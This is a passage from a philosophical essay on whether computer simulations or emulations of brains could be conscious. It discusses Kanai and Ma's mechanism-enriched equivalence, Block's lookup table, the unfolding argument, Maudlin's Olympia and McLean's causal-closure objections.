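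*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

Here *x* is the system's state, *I* is its input and *O* is its output. The rule *f* gives the next state and the rule *g* gives the output. Another system, with rules *F* and *G*, simulates the original if it starts in a similar state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It also emulates the original if *F* is the same rule as *f* once we relabel the states.

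Sandberg and Bostrom admit that nobody could simulate a brain by this strict standard. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the model and the brain grows until they no longer match. They suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model would do something the original brain might have done, though not exactly what it went on to do.

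*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention, it would probably make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

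In this vocabulary, most functionalists who say that a simulated brain would have a mind should say "emulated" instead. "Emulation" has its own problems, but critics can fairly object to "simulation" because it also covers models that match only a brain's outputs.

The word "emulation" comes from computing. *emulation*, a glossary entry by the industrial equipment maker Schneider Electric, takes its definition from a 2017 international standard. One data processing system emulates another if it accepts the same data, executes the same programs and achieves the same results. A console emulator qualifies. IEEE's *Emulation* explains that it translates the old machine's instructions into the new machine's, so the old software runs without modification. A brain doesn't obviously execute programs, and computational functionalists and their opponents disagree partly about whether it is a data processing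 system at all. Anyone who speaks of emulating a brain in this sense has therefore taken a side in that dispute. Sandberg and Bostrom avoid this by extending the word to brains only by analogy.

They also define an emulation as a model that has all the "relevant properties" of the original, and they call the choice of those properties a crucial issue. A console emulator copies what the processor does to the contents of memory but leaves out the electronics, because players don't care about them. If we count consciousness as a relevant property of a brain, then a brain emulation is conscious by definition, and the question becomes whether any program could be one. The same applies to Sandberg and Bostrom's term "mind emulation", which means a brain emulator accurate enough to produce "the phenomenological effects of a mind". A sceptic can accept this definition and deny that a digital computer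 will ever run one. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report, so when they call a model an emulation they don't imply that it feels anything.

### Four relations in place of one word

Kanai and Ma replace the single word with four relations between a system and its target.

External simulation requires only that an observer interpret the system's states as representing the target's. Implementation requires the system's physical states to change according to the computation's rules, for every input and disturbance those rules cover. Intrinsic realisation also requires that the states be the system's own, meaning that the differences between them affect what the system does whether or not anyone has labelled them. Duplication requires the system to have the same organisation as the target and be made of the same physical material.

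The table applies these definitions and the earlier ones to four examples. A connectome file is a stored map of a brain's neurons and their connections.

| | Film of a brain's neurons | Connectome file | Climate model | Console emulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates a process over time | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Responds to inputs as its target would | no | no | roughly | yes |
| Emulates its target | no | no | no | yes |
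| Externally simulates its target | yes | only the wiring | yes | yes |
| Implements its target's computation | no | no | only if the atmosphere computes | yes |
| Intrinsically realises that computation | no | no | only if the atmosphere computes | probably |
| Duplicates its target | no | no | no | no |

The entry for the console emulator is "probably" because Kanai and Ma don't assume that the states of a program on an ordinary computer are the computer's own. The emulator would duplicate the console only if it were another console of the same make. The connectome file does nothing until somebody loads it into a program that calculates how the neurons would behave, and then it is the running program that simulates the brain.

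Mikula's film counts as an external simulation, as the functionalists Kanai and Ma define it, because an observer can interpret its pixels as neurons. So he was entitled to call the film a simulation in that sense. But this doesn't help his argument, because Kanai and Ma deny that external simulation is enough for consciousness. They think consciousness depends on intrinsic realisation and doesn't require duplication.

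Functionalists distinguish two meanings of the slogan "a simulation is not the real thing". It can mean that the simulation isn't made of the same stuff as its target, which is true of every brain model on a computer. It can also mean that the simulation lacks the organisation that consciousness depends on, which needs a separate argument. Those who deny that a simulation can have a mind often establish the first claim and then assert the second without arguing for it.

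The distinction doesn't settle the argument in the functionalists' favour either, because realising a thing's organisation produces the thing only if nothing else is needed. A climate model arguably realises a coarse version of the atmosphere's organisation, but it produces no weather.

### Stating the dispute without the word

One way to test whether a dispute is merely verbal is to ban the disputed word. If both sides can still state everything they believe without it, and they no longer disagree, they were arguing about the word.

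The disagreement over the film is about the meaning of the word "simulation". Stated without that word, Mikula's claim is that playing back a stored record of a brain's activity doesn't produce consciousness, and his opponents agree.

Mikula also proposed a version of the film in which only the first picture is given and a rule determines each later pixel from all the pixels in the previous picture. One participant asked whether he had changed anything physical or was only describing the same file in another way. If the file still contains 1,000 stored pictures, the new description makes no difference, because deleting a pixel still has no effect on the next picture. If a machine instead computes each picture from the one before, it is no longer playing a recording.

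Another participant imagined this kind of process being done by hand. A person would be given a printout of the first picture and a set of rules for how neurons behave, and would work out the later pictures in a gigantic notebook. (At one neuron a second, each picture would take over 3,000 years.) The participant thought that this might produce a conscious experience, but that copying out the finished film never would. Mikula found it implausible that his revised film was conscious, though he allowed that his intuition about such an extreme case could be wrong. This disagreement remains under the ban, because it is about whether calculating each state of a brain's neurons from the ones before produces experience, regardless of what does the calculating.

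Avoiding the phrase "causal structure" wouldn't end the dispute either, because the two sides already agree about how the computer works and disagree about which of its workings matter to consciousness. One participant did suspect that he and Mikula meant different things by the phrase, and Mikula later agreed that much depended on how one defined it.

The word "conscious" is harder to do without. One participant argued that learning that an unknown object is conscious helps us predict things about it, such as whether it could find its way out of a maze or discuss philosophy. He thought a definition that separated a brain from a perfect simulation of it would be of little use, because the two would behave alike. Mikula replied that this was circular, since an accurate simulation of a person will claim to be conscious just because it is accurate. But Mikula's own working test required a thing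 to behave like an awake human and also to have a living human brain or something like one. The participant's use of the word makes it almost certain that a perfect simulation counts as conscious, while Mikula's test is hard for anything on an ordinary computer to pass.

Another participant suggested banning "consciousness" and talking instead about "self-awareness", by which he meant an ability to process information about oneself. Mikula objected, correctly, that this already treats consciousness as a kind of computation. The test fails whenever the replacement assumes one side's answer. A more neutral replacement is to ask whether there is anything it is like to be the machine. Mikula and most of his opponents could ask this question, but would answer it differently.

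The participant who preferred "self-awareness" also asked which observations would show that Mikula was right and functionalists were wrong. Mikula answered that there are no objective tests for consciousness. The participant thought that a notion of consciousness nobody could test lay outside science. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the dispute is only about words. A researcher about to run a model of a brain in severe pain would want to know whether anyone was going to suffer, and they couldn't learn that from a decision about how to use the word "conscious".

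### What follows from calling something a simulation

Reichert says that one system simulates another when we can answer questions about the second by observing and manipulating the first. This doesn't require a computer. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, simulates the planets because its parts are arranged as the planets are.

A single model can also have several targets. A weight bouncing on a spring and a pendulum making small swings both follow the equation *a* = −*cx*. For the weight, *x* is its distance from the resting position, *a* is its acceleration, and *c* is the spring's stiffness divided by the weight's mass. For the pendulum, *x* is its angle, *a* is the acceleration of that angle, and *c* is the strength of gravity divided by the pendulum's length. If a one-kilogram weight hangs on a spring with a stiffness of 9.8 newtons per metre, and the pendulum is one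 metre long, *c* is 9.8 for both. Each takes about two seconds to go back and forth, and one run of a program describes them both. Whether the program is simulating the spring or the pendulum depends on what the user wants to know, not on anything in the computer.

Using a machine to simulate a brain neither gives the machine a mind nor takes one away. "It simulates a brain, therefore it thinks" is a bad argument, and so is the inference that something can't think because it is a simulation. A doctor might study one identical twin's brain to predict how the other's will respond to a drug. The twin being studied then serves as a simulation of her sister, but she is still conscious.

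People who call a brain model "only a simulation" usually mean that it lacks what matters, not just that someone is using it as a model. That begs the question against functionalists, who dispute it. Replying that the simulation *is* the thing also begs the question, because it assumes that a mind contains nothing that the model leaves out. Kanai and Ma avoid this by leaving open whether consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic organisation. Their conclusion about brain models is conditional on the assumption that it does, and they admit that the conclusion follows almost immediately from their definitions.

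A participant in the discussion with Mikula made a less careful argument. He said that a photograph of a dolphin can't swim but a robot built from a perfect three-dimensional scan of one could, and he invited readers to replace "dolphin" with "brain" and "swim" with "think". The comparison is a good reply to the film example, since a film is like the photograph. But the robot swims because it pushes against real water, and a computer model of a dolphin doesn't swim, however accurate it is. The comparison therefore better supports thinking in an artificial brain whose physical parts act on one another as neurons do than in a program on an ordinary computer. To cover the program as well, he added that thinking is a computational process, which is the claim Mikula had doubted.

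## Whether responding to inputs as a brain does is enough

Mikula's opponents ruled out the film of a brain because a film doesn't respond to its inputs. Some people make the stronger claim that responding correctly is all a mind requires. On their view, a model that gave the same responses as a brain to every possible series of inputs would be a brain in every sense that matters. But some devices that would pass this test work nothing like a brain.

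### A machine that looks up its answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks. This view is based on Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Block's counterexample is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies.

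Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, and keep those in which the second speaker always makes sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything.

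Block compares a machine that takes its replies from a list with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man seems brilliant but is only relaying other people's moves, and the machine similarly relays its programmers' replies. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had arisen by a cosmic accident, because its own information processing would still be so simple.

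The list would also be impossibly long. Block uses an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each series of remarks the judge might make. But after about seven minutes the judge would have typed six sentences, and the machine would need

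(10¹⁵)⁶ = 10⁹⁰

stored replies for that turn alone. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Block answers that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested requiring an intelligent system to produce its replies without this explosion in size. Block points out that this requirement would give up the original claim, because it restricts what happens inside the system. He is right, but a machine that looked up whole conversations would be too large to build, so any machine people actually talk to must be doing more than that.

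Functionalists have generally accepted Block's lesson, as Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) note in *When philosophical nuance matters*. If Aunt Bertha believes that it is raining, this one belief can make her worry about her washing, refuse a walk and ask for her umbrella. In the lookup table, each of these replies is a separate entry, and changing one would leave the others as they were. No single state of the machine produces all of them, as the belief does in Aunt Bertha. A functionalist can therefore deny that the table has a mind without objecting to what it is made of.

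Block also imagines a robot whose computer stores a description of someone's neurons and calculates how they will change. He suspects that the robot would only be manipulating descriptions of thoughts. To support this, he replaces the computer with a small man who speaks only Chinese and uses a manual of the person's psychology to work out which English sounds the robot should make. When someone asks the robot for its favourite philosopher, it replies "Heraclitus", although the man understands neither the question nor the answer.

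Block admits this argument is incomplete, and he thinks some systems in which little people manipulate symbols are intelligent. He says in a footnote that the robot with the manual isn't intelligent, because its states don't affect one another as a person's mental states do. The lookup table also fails this test. A neuron-by-neuron simulation may pass it, since changing the number for one neuron changes the numbers for others. So Block's reason for denying the table a mind doesn't clearly apply to the simulation.

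### Four ways to build a two-bit machine

Kanai and Ma use their two-part system to show how devices with the same responses can differ inside. The output is *x*. If *u* is the input, the system's rule is

*x*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) and *y*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) ⊕ *u*(*t*),

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. Suppose *x* and *y* start at 0 and the system receives the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1.

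| Moment | *x* (the output) | *y* | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | |

At moment 3, for example, *x* takes the 1 that *y* had at moment 2, and *y* is 1 because *x* was 0 and the input was 1. The outputs over the whole run are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.

An engineer could build a copy of this system from two registers, which are memory cells that the machine overwrites at every step. The copy would be recurrent, meaning that its parts affect themselves through a loop.

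In an unfolded copy, *x* and *y* each have a separate part for every moment, ten in all, and parts affect only later parts. For example, the parts for moment 2 set the parts for moment 3. The machine uses each part only once.

A lookup table stores the right output for every series of inputs. It needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 entries for five moments, and each further moment roughly doubles the total. A playback device stores only the five outputs of the original run and displays them in order.

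The next table shows what each device's output would be if someone changed an input or interfered with *y*.

| | Recurrent copy | Unfolded copy | Lookup table | Playback device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Third input is 1 instead of 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| *y* forced to 0 at moment 2 only | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | has no *y* | has no *y* |
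| *y* clamped at 0 from moment 2 onwards | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, but only by forcing a series of parts | has no *y* | has no *y* |

The playback device gives the wrong output as soon as an input changes. Tests of inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish the other three devices, so we have to interfere with their internal parts.

If we clamp the recurrent copy's *y* register at 0, *x* keeps copying that 0 and the output never rises to 1. The lookup table has nothing to clamp. We could rewrite its entries to give the same outputs, but changing one entry wouldn't change the rest.

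The unfolded copy is a closer match. Setting its *y* part for moment 2 to 0 has the same effect as briefly resetting the register. But this part does nothing after moment 3, so no single part of the unfolded copy corresponds to a register that we can hold at 0 for the whole run.

### What counts as the same mechanism

Kanai and Ma had previously defined a system's functional states by the outputs they would lead to under every possible series of inputs. By that definition a complete lookup table is equivalent to the recurrent system, and so is a complete unfolded copy. They now think this leaves out the internal differences that are likely to matter for consciousness. Their new definition, which they call mechanism-enriched equivalence, treats two states *s* and *s*′ as the same if

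*ρ*(*s*)(*a*, *ω*, *J*) = *ρ*(*s*′)(*a*, *ω*, *J*) for every *a*, *ω* and *J*.

Here *a* is an intervention (such as clamping *y*), *ω* is a series of inputs, *J* is the set of parts we measure, and the function *ρ* gives the measurements that would result. The two states must therefore lead to the same measurements inside the system as well as at its output, whatever we do to it.

To compare a model *M* with its target *B*, Kanai and Ma pair up the two systems' states, interventions, inputs and measurements. If *h* stands for all these pairings and Δ gives a system's next state, *M* must satisfy

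*h*(Δ*ᴮ*(*s*, *a*, *ω*)) = Δ*ᴹ*(*h*(*s*), *h*(*a*), *h*(*ω*)).

Running the target and then translating its new state must give the same result as translating first and then running the model. Suppose *h* pairs 1 with a high voltage and 0 with a low one. Given the input 1, the two-bit system goes from 0, 1 to 1, 1, which translates to high, high. If we translate first, the recurrent copy starts at low, high and also goes to high, high.

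The measurements must match in the same way, the states must be each system's own, and the model must include any parts of the body or surroundings that belong to the target. The recurrent copy can meet all these conditions, but the unfolded copy fails because it has no single part that we could clamp as we clamp the register.

Kanai and Ma then prove a preservation theorem. Suppose that some conscious property *Q*, such as being in pain, depends only on a system's internal causal organisation, *K*. There is then a rule *F* that determines *Q* from *K*, and it gives the same answer whenever two systems' organisations match. If *M* has the same organisation as *B*, it follows that

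*Q*(*M*) = *F*(*K*(*M*)) = *F*(*K*(*B*)) = *Q*(*B*).

So if the brain is in pain, the model is too. Kanai and Ma admit that this conclusion follows almost at once from their definitions. The proof uses only the fact that two systems with the same organisation share any property that depends only on organisation. Anyone who assumed that digestion depended only on organisation could prove in the same way that a simulated stomach digests. The theorem therefore gives no reason to believe that consciousness depends only on organisation, the claim biological naturalists dispute.

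No model will match a brain exactly, so Kanai and Ma also give an approximate version. If the organisations of *M* and *B* differ by less than *ε*, their conscious properties differ by less than *Lε*, where *L* is a fixed number. This assumes that small changes in organisation can't produce large changes in experience. If they can, a model would have to copy whatever details cause the large changes.

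The definition is more useful than the theorem, because it explains how someone can reject the lookup table without rejecting every simulation. But Kanai and Ma leave open whether the persistent register, which the unfolded copy lacks, matters to consciousness.

### Unfolding a brain

Some theories of consciousness imply that the difference between the recurrent and unfolded copies matters. According to integrated information theory, a system in which influence runs only forwards can't be conscious. Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that a person sees something consciously only when signals from later visual areas return to earlier ones.

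In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) object that scientists could never have evidence for such theories. Mathematicians have proved that large enough feed-forward and recurrent networks can both approximate any function from inputs to outputs as closely as we like. So for any brain with feedback, there could be a feed-forward system that responds the same way.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an example with two networks of four units. In one, each unit combines the states of the other three, with random errors. The other is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it, also with errors. In both networks, the output two steps later matches the input about 58% of the time, whatever state the network started in. But the first network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the second has none. This equivalence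 holds only for a delay of two steps, so it is weaker than the one Doerig and colleagues have in mind.

An unfolded copy of a whole brain would need new parts for every moment, like the unfolded copy of the two-bit machine. If it had a new set of 100 billion neurons for each millisecond, one hour would take

10¹¹ × 3.6 million = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ neurons.

This is far more than any brain has, but it is negligible compared with Block's table.

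The unfolding argument has four premises. First, scientists test theories of consciousness with physical measurements that rely on people's reports, such as pressing a button when they see a shape. Second, every recurrent system has a feed-forward counterpart with the same inputs and outputs. Third, an experiment can't distinguish the two systems unless it examines their internal workings. Fourth, scientists can't assume in advance that certain brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

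Suppose a recurrent robot and a feed-forward robot give identical reports in every experiment. If defenders of a theory that consciousness requires feedback accept that the feed-forward robot is conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, their only evidence is the theory itself. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are "either false or outside the realm of science".

Usher and colleagues reply that if the argument makes a theory about feedback untestable, it makes functionalism untestable too, because systems can also produce the same responses by different algorithms, as Block's machine and a person would. *Falsification and consciousness* generalises the point with a "substitution argument", in which another kind of system, such as a Turing machine, replaces a brain and gives the same reports. The problem then affects any theory that predicts experience from a system's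 internal workings, as long as scientists infer the experience from reports alone. A theory could avoid the problem by making consciousness depend only on responses, but it would then have to count the lookup table as conscious.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer their critics with a further objection in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They argue that if integrated information theory is true, consciousness has no effect on anything measurable, including what people say about it. People's reports of their consciousness would then be untrustworthy, but the theory's axioms rely on those reports.

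This last step seems unjustified. A smoke alarm going off is good evidence of smoke even though a recording could make the same sound. Similarly, if human brains use feedback to produce reports of experience, those reports could be good evidence about people's experience even though another system could produce the same reports without feedback. For this kind of reason, Usher and colleagues recommend testing theories on humans first. But such tests can't establish how far a theory applies to very different systems, such as a simulated brain.

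Usher and colleagues also describe a later version of the argument that replaces the feed-forward network with a computer simulation of a brain. A robot controlled by the simulation would pass every test of consciousness that the original person would. Supporters infer that we would have no reason to call only one of them conscious. But a robot with a big enough lookup table would pass the same tests, and most functionalists think we would have good reason to treat it differently.

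Functionalists can disagree about the unfolded brain. It performs the same calculations as the original, each in a separate place, so someone who thinks only the algorithm matters could accept that it is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that people can also interpret recurrent processing theory as a claim about the algorithm. If the theory is instead a claim about physical causes, it implies that the unfolded brain isn't conscious. Under either interpretation, the lookup table isn't conscious, because it doesn't perform the calculations.

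### Olympia and her idle machinery

Chalmers, like Kanai and Ma, excludes playback devices by appealing to what a system would have done if its inputs or states had been different. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) questions whether what a system would have done can affect what it is experiencing now.

Maudlin begins with a computer called Klara, which runs a program that supposedly produces an experience, such as a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each representing a binary digit by being full or empty, and Klara reads, fills and drains them as the program requires. Maudlin then picks one run of the program and rearranges the troughs in the order that Klara uses them. If Klara uses a trough more than once, he puts another trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same digit.

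A much simpler machine, an arm with a hose, can now make the same changes to the troughs. It moves from left to right, filling some troughs and knocking the plugs out of others. Its movements don't depend on what the troughs contain, so it is only playing back what Klara would have done.

Maudlin next connects each trough to a float and a complete copy of Klara. A block of wood in the copy's gears holds it at the corresponding step. If a trough's water level differs from its level on the original run, the float moves and pulls the block out with a chain. That copy of Klara then takes over, and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It does what the program requires whatever the troughs contain at the start. But on the original run, the floats don't move and every copy of Klara stays still.

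We can do the same with the two-bit machine by adding spare recurrent copies to the device that plays back 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Each moment gets one spare, paused in the state the system had at that moment. If an input differs from the original, that moment's spare takes over. For example, if the third input is 1 instead of 0, the spare with both registers at 1 starts up, and the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, as they should be. With the original inputs, none of the spares ever runs.

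Maudlin uses Olympia to argue that three claims can't all be true. The first is that running the right program is enough for an experience. The second is that nothing can have the experience without performing some nontrivial computation. The third is that an experience depends only on the physical activity at the time, so adding an object that does nothing can't create or destroy it. The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm alone doesn't. But the only difference between them is machinery that does nothing, so the third claim implies that either both have a toothache or neither does.

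In one variation, Maudlin hangs a thin strip of metal between the gears of each copy of Klara. The strips touch nothing, but they would jam the gears if a copy started to move. Olympia could then no longer respond correctly to other inputs, so the toothache should disappear. In another variation, the chains slowly rust, and the toothache should stop once they are too weak to pull out the blocks, even though nothing ever pulls on them.

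Maudlin makes a similar point about brains. Suppose a person's neurons show exactly the same activity during two periods, but between them someone cuts a connection that plays no part in either. If consciousness depends on what the brain would have done given other inputs, the person might have been conscious only during the first period, which Maudlin finds incredible.

Maudlin is arguing against the claim that running the right program is enough for consciousness, even if most of the machinery that makes it the right program is doing nothing. His argument doesn't depend on troughs and hoses being the wrong sort of material. He gives no weight to that intuition, because he finds it just as mysterious that neurons produce experience. He also doesn't reject functionalism in general. He thinks a silicon or even a hydraulic brain could be conscious if its parts actually affected one another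 in the right way.

### Whether Olympia really runs the program

One reply is to accept that idle parts matter. Mallah points out in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* that a motionless part still obeys the laws of physics. It stays still because the forces on it cancel, and it would move if they didn't. Computation consists of such if-then relations, so someone who thinks computation produces consciousness should expect these relations to matter. This view is consistent, but it doesn't explain how a strip of metal that touches nothing could stop a toothache.

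Other replies deny that Olympia performs the relevant computation. Eric Barnes (1991) argues in *The causal history of computational activity* that a system's inputs must play an active part in causing its outputs. On the original run, the water in the troughs doesn't guide the arm, so Olympia isn't computing anything from it. Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the computations that actually take place.

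In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Colin Klein (2008) argues that computing depends on the dispositions of the parts that are actually changing. A machine can therefore run a program on some inputs without the extra machinery it would need for others. On his view, Klara would still compute if its unused parts were removed, and attaching unused copies of Klara to the arm wouldn't make the arm compute.

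Kanai and Ma give a similar reply. In the recurrent copy, the *y* register helps to produce the actual output, since the machine reads it and writes to it at every step. The same register determines what would have happened if *y* had been different. The spare machinery in Olympia determines only what would have happened, so they don't count it as part of the system's present organisation. (They describe the arm as the idle part, but in Maudlin's example the arm does all the work and the copies of Klara are idle. Their reply still works once we correct this.)

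Barnes, Klein, and Kanai and Ma can therefore distinguish Olympia from an ordinary computer without claiming that idle machinery creates experience. But they have to give up Maudlin's first claim as he states it. Olympia goes through the right states and would do the right thing with any input, so by the usual definition it is running the program. If it still lacks the toothache, running the program isn't enough. Maudlin ends with much the same conclusion, suggesting that a system's present physical activity must directly support the dispositions that matter.

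Olympia counts against defining a mind by its program alone, but a defender of simulated brains can concede this and still think that a simulation could have the right causal organisation. A normal brain simulation calculates each state from the previous one, using the numbers it stores for the neurons, whereas Olympia is a recording with idle computers attached.

It is harder to say exactly which parts are idle. When the arm passes a trough, it releases a latch so that the float can move, but the float stays where it is. A register that holds a 0 for several steps doesn't change either, yet the machine keeps reading and using the 0. A silent neuron may be more like the register, because other neurons would behave differently if it fired. But the person in Maudlin's example also has connections that carry no signals throughout the experience. Kanai and Ma need a more precise rule for deciding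 whether these connections belong to the brain's present organisation.

Mallah describes a computer with the opposite problem to Olympia's. An external monitor would force the computer back to a fixed sequence of states if it departed from that sequence, but the computer follows the sequence on its own, so the monitor never acts. The computer works just as it would without the monitor, even though it would no longer respond correctly to other inputs with the monitor attached. Mallah treats the monitor as a source of inputs rather than as part of the system. Klein's view also sensibly implies that the computer is still computing, because the monitor doesn't change the dispositions of its working parts.

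These replies don't answer Bishop's argument, in which engineers gradually replace a conscious robot's rules with fixed instructions while the remaining parts stay active. Mallah responds by imagining surgeons who remove a brain piece by piece, each time supplying the remaining part with exactly the signals the missing pieces would have sent. What is left of the brain works as before, so it never registers a change. But the last few cells can't support all of the original experience. Experience can therefore shrink without the person noticing, and the same could happen as fixed instructions replace the robot's rules.

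This is a good answer to Bishop, but it conflicts with Chalmers's replacement argument, which assumes that the patient would notice such a change. Mallah recognises that many computational functionalists have accepted this assumption and argues that they should now reject it. If they do, they need another reason to think that experience would survive replacing neurons with chips.

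## How much of a brain a model must copy, and what present models copy

A functionalist who thinks that a simulated brain could have a mind has to say which of the brain's details the simulation must copy because they are part of the organisation that makes the mind, and which it can leave out because they belong only to the material carrying it. The answer determines the model's grain, the level of detail at which it describes the brain. A modeller can describe a neuron as a switch that is either firing or silent, or as a voltage that rises and falls with incoming signals. A finer model divides the neuron into compartments with their own ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through its membrane, and the finest would track every molecule.

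Neuroscientists don't agree on how detailed a model has to be. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and diffusing signal molecules among the things a model might need to include, and they think only experiments can settle which are necessary. The question matters more to functionalists than to their opponents, because Searle would deny a mind even to a program that tracked every atom, and Seth would still require the machine to be alive.

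### An atomic simulation and a practical one

In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean separates two functionalist claims. The theoretical claim is that a computer that perfectly simulated a brain's physics down to the atoms would have the same conscious experience as the brain. The practical claim is that the same would be true of a much coarser simulation that could run in real time on a conventional computer small enough to fit on the surface of the Earth.

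McLean rejects both the theoretical and the practical claim. A later essay, *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, summarises the argument that the theoretical claim is wrong because computation belongs to our descriptions of a system and consciousness doesn't. Searle and Lerchner make similar arguments. The case against the practical claim is about how brains work, so it matters even to someone who accepts the theoretical claim.

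A program that fits on Earth has to ignore nearly everything about the brain's atoms and molecules. McLean argues that its description of the brain must still contain everything the experience depends on, and that it must be causally closed, meaning that it includes all the information needed to predict its own next state. For example, the colour of a traffic light isn't a closed description, because knowing that the light is red doesn't tell us whether it will be red in a second. The colour together with the time left on the timer is closed, and we can ignore the temperature of the bulb. In symbols, if *a*(*s*) is the description of a physical state *s*, and *N*(*s*) is the physical state that follows it, the description is closed if

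*a*(*s*) = *a*(*s*′) implies *a*(*N*(*s*)) = *a*(*N*(*s*′)).

McLean starts with a description that mentions only which neurons are firing. If something else affects the firing, the modeller has to add it, along with whatever affects that in turn, and each addition makes the program harder to run. McLean doubts that any description of the brain includes enough of these influences and is still simple enough to run.

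### Whether evolution kept software apart from hardware

McLean's first reason for doubt is that such a description would have served no purpose in evolution. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines, but a brain never has to run another brain's program. McLean doesn't count learning as loading new software, since a web browser is the same program whichever site its user visits. The separation also uses extra energy. McLean says that neuromorphic computers, which tie software and hardware closely together, can be 10,000 times as efficient as ordinary processors. Like Seth, McLean also thinks that evolution tangles new features up with old ones, as a hurried programmer scatters new lines through existing code.

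*The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* argues that asking about hardware and software is a mistake. A mechanical adder carries out an algorithm for adding binary numbers, even though it has no software and nobody can say where its hardware ends. We can predict its answer from the positions of its moving parts without knowing what they are made of. So a machine can have a causally closed description without being programmable, and McLean's argument shows only that evolution had no reason to make brains programmable.

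Natural selection would have favoured brains whose workings withstand small disturbances, because a hungry, feverish or cold animal still has to recognise a predator. McLean's comparison with the hurried programmer makes it likely that a closed description of the brain would be messy, but it doesn't show that the description would have to include the molecules.

### Chemistry and noise

McLean's other reason is that so many things besides spikes affect a neuron's firing. The main example is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. In a 2022 paper that McLean quotes, Rosa Cao explains that ATP also carries signals. It spreads waves of calcium through glial cells called astrocytes, and these waves affect neurons. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons fire less and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. Inside neurons, it is a source of cyclic AMP, which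 can help change a neuron's responses in less than a second. A modeller who included ATP would also have to predict how it spreads, which depends on temperature, electromagnetic fields and ion channels.

More direct evidence comes from *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often didn't follow the anatomical connections, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The wiring alone is therefore not a complete description of the worm's nervous system.

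One reader of McLean's essay pointed out that perfect closure is impossible even for a laptop, since a loose wire can change what it does, and McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees. Another suggested that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error, because the brain has enough redundancy to compute the same things without it. McLean replied that each such mechanism may be unlikely to matter, but there are so many that at least one probably does. The second reader answered that McLean would also have to show that the ones that matter take a lot of computation to simulate. This last point seems right. If adenosine matters only because it makes neurons less excitable as the day goes on, a few extra numbers might capture its effect.

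Random noise is even easier to leave out. If jostling molecules make a neuron fire sometimes slightly early and sometimes slightly late, the jitter need not be a step in any algorithm, and a model can replace it with random numbers. Warming a room by a tenth of a degree would change some of these events in a person's brain, and eventually perhaps what they were thinking about, but it wouldn't make them any less conscious. McLean argues against the claim that a simulation would have exactly *the same* experience as the brain. In the later essay, McLean accepts that the arguments are much weaker against the claim that it would have a similar experience, or some experience.

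Leaving out a chemical signal can do more harm than leaving out noise, because the errors don't cancel. In the comments on Zeleznikow-Johnston's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, one reader gives the example of LSD. Perhaps a millionth of a gram of a dose reaches the brain, about ten molecules per synapse, yet this transforms a person's experience. Another reader replies that LSD has clear effects even on small groups of neurons in a dish, so modellers could catch a mistake of that size by comparing simulated neurons with real ones. That is a good answer for signals researchers know to test, but a model could still fail in conditions nobody had thought to check.

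### What else could do a neuron's job

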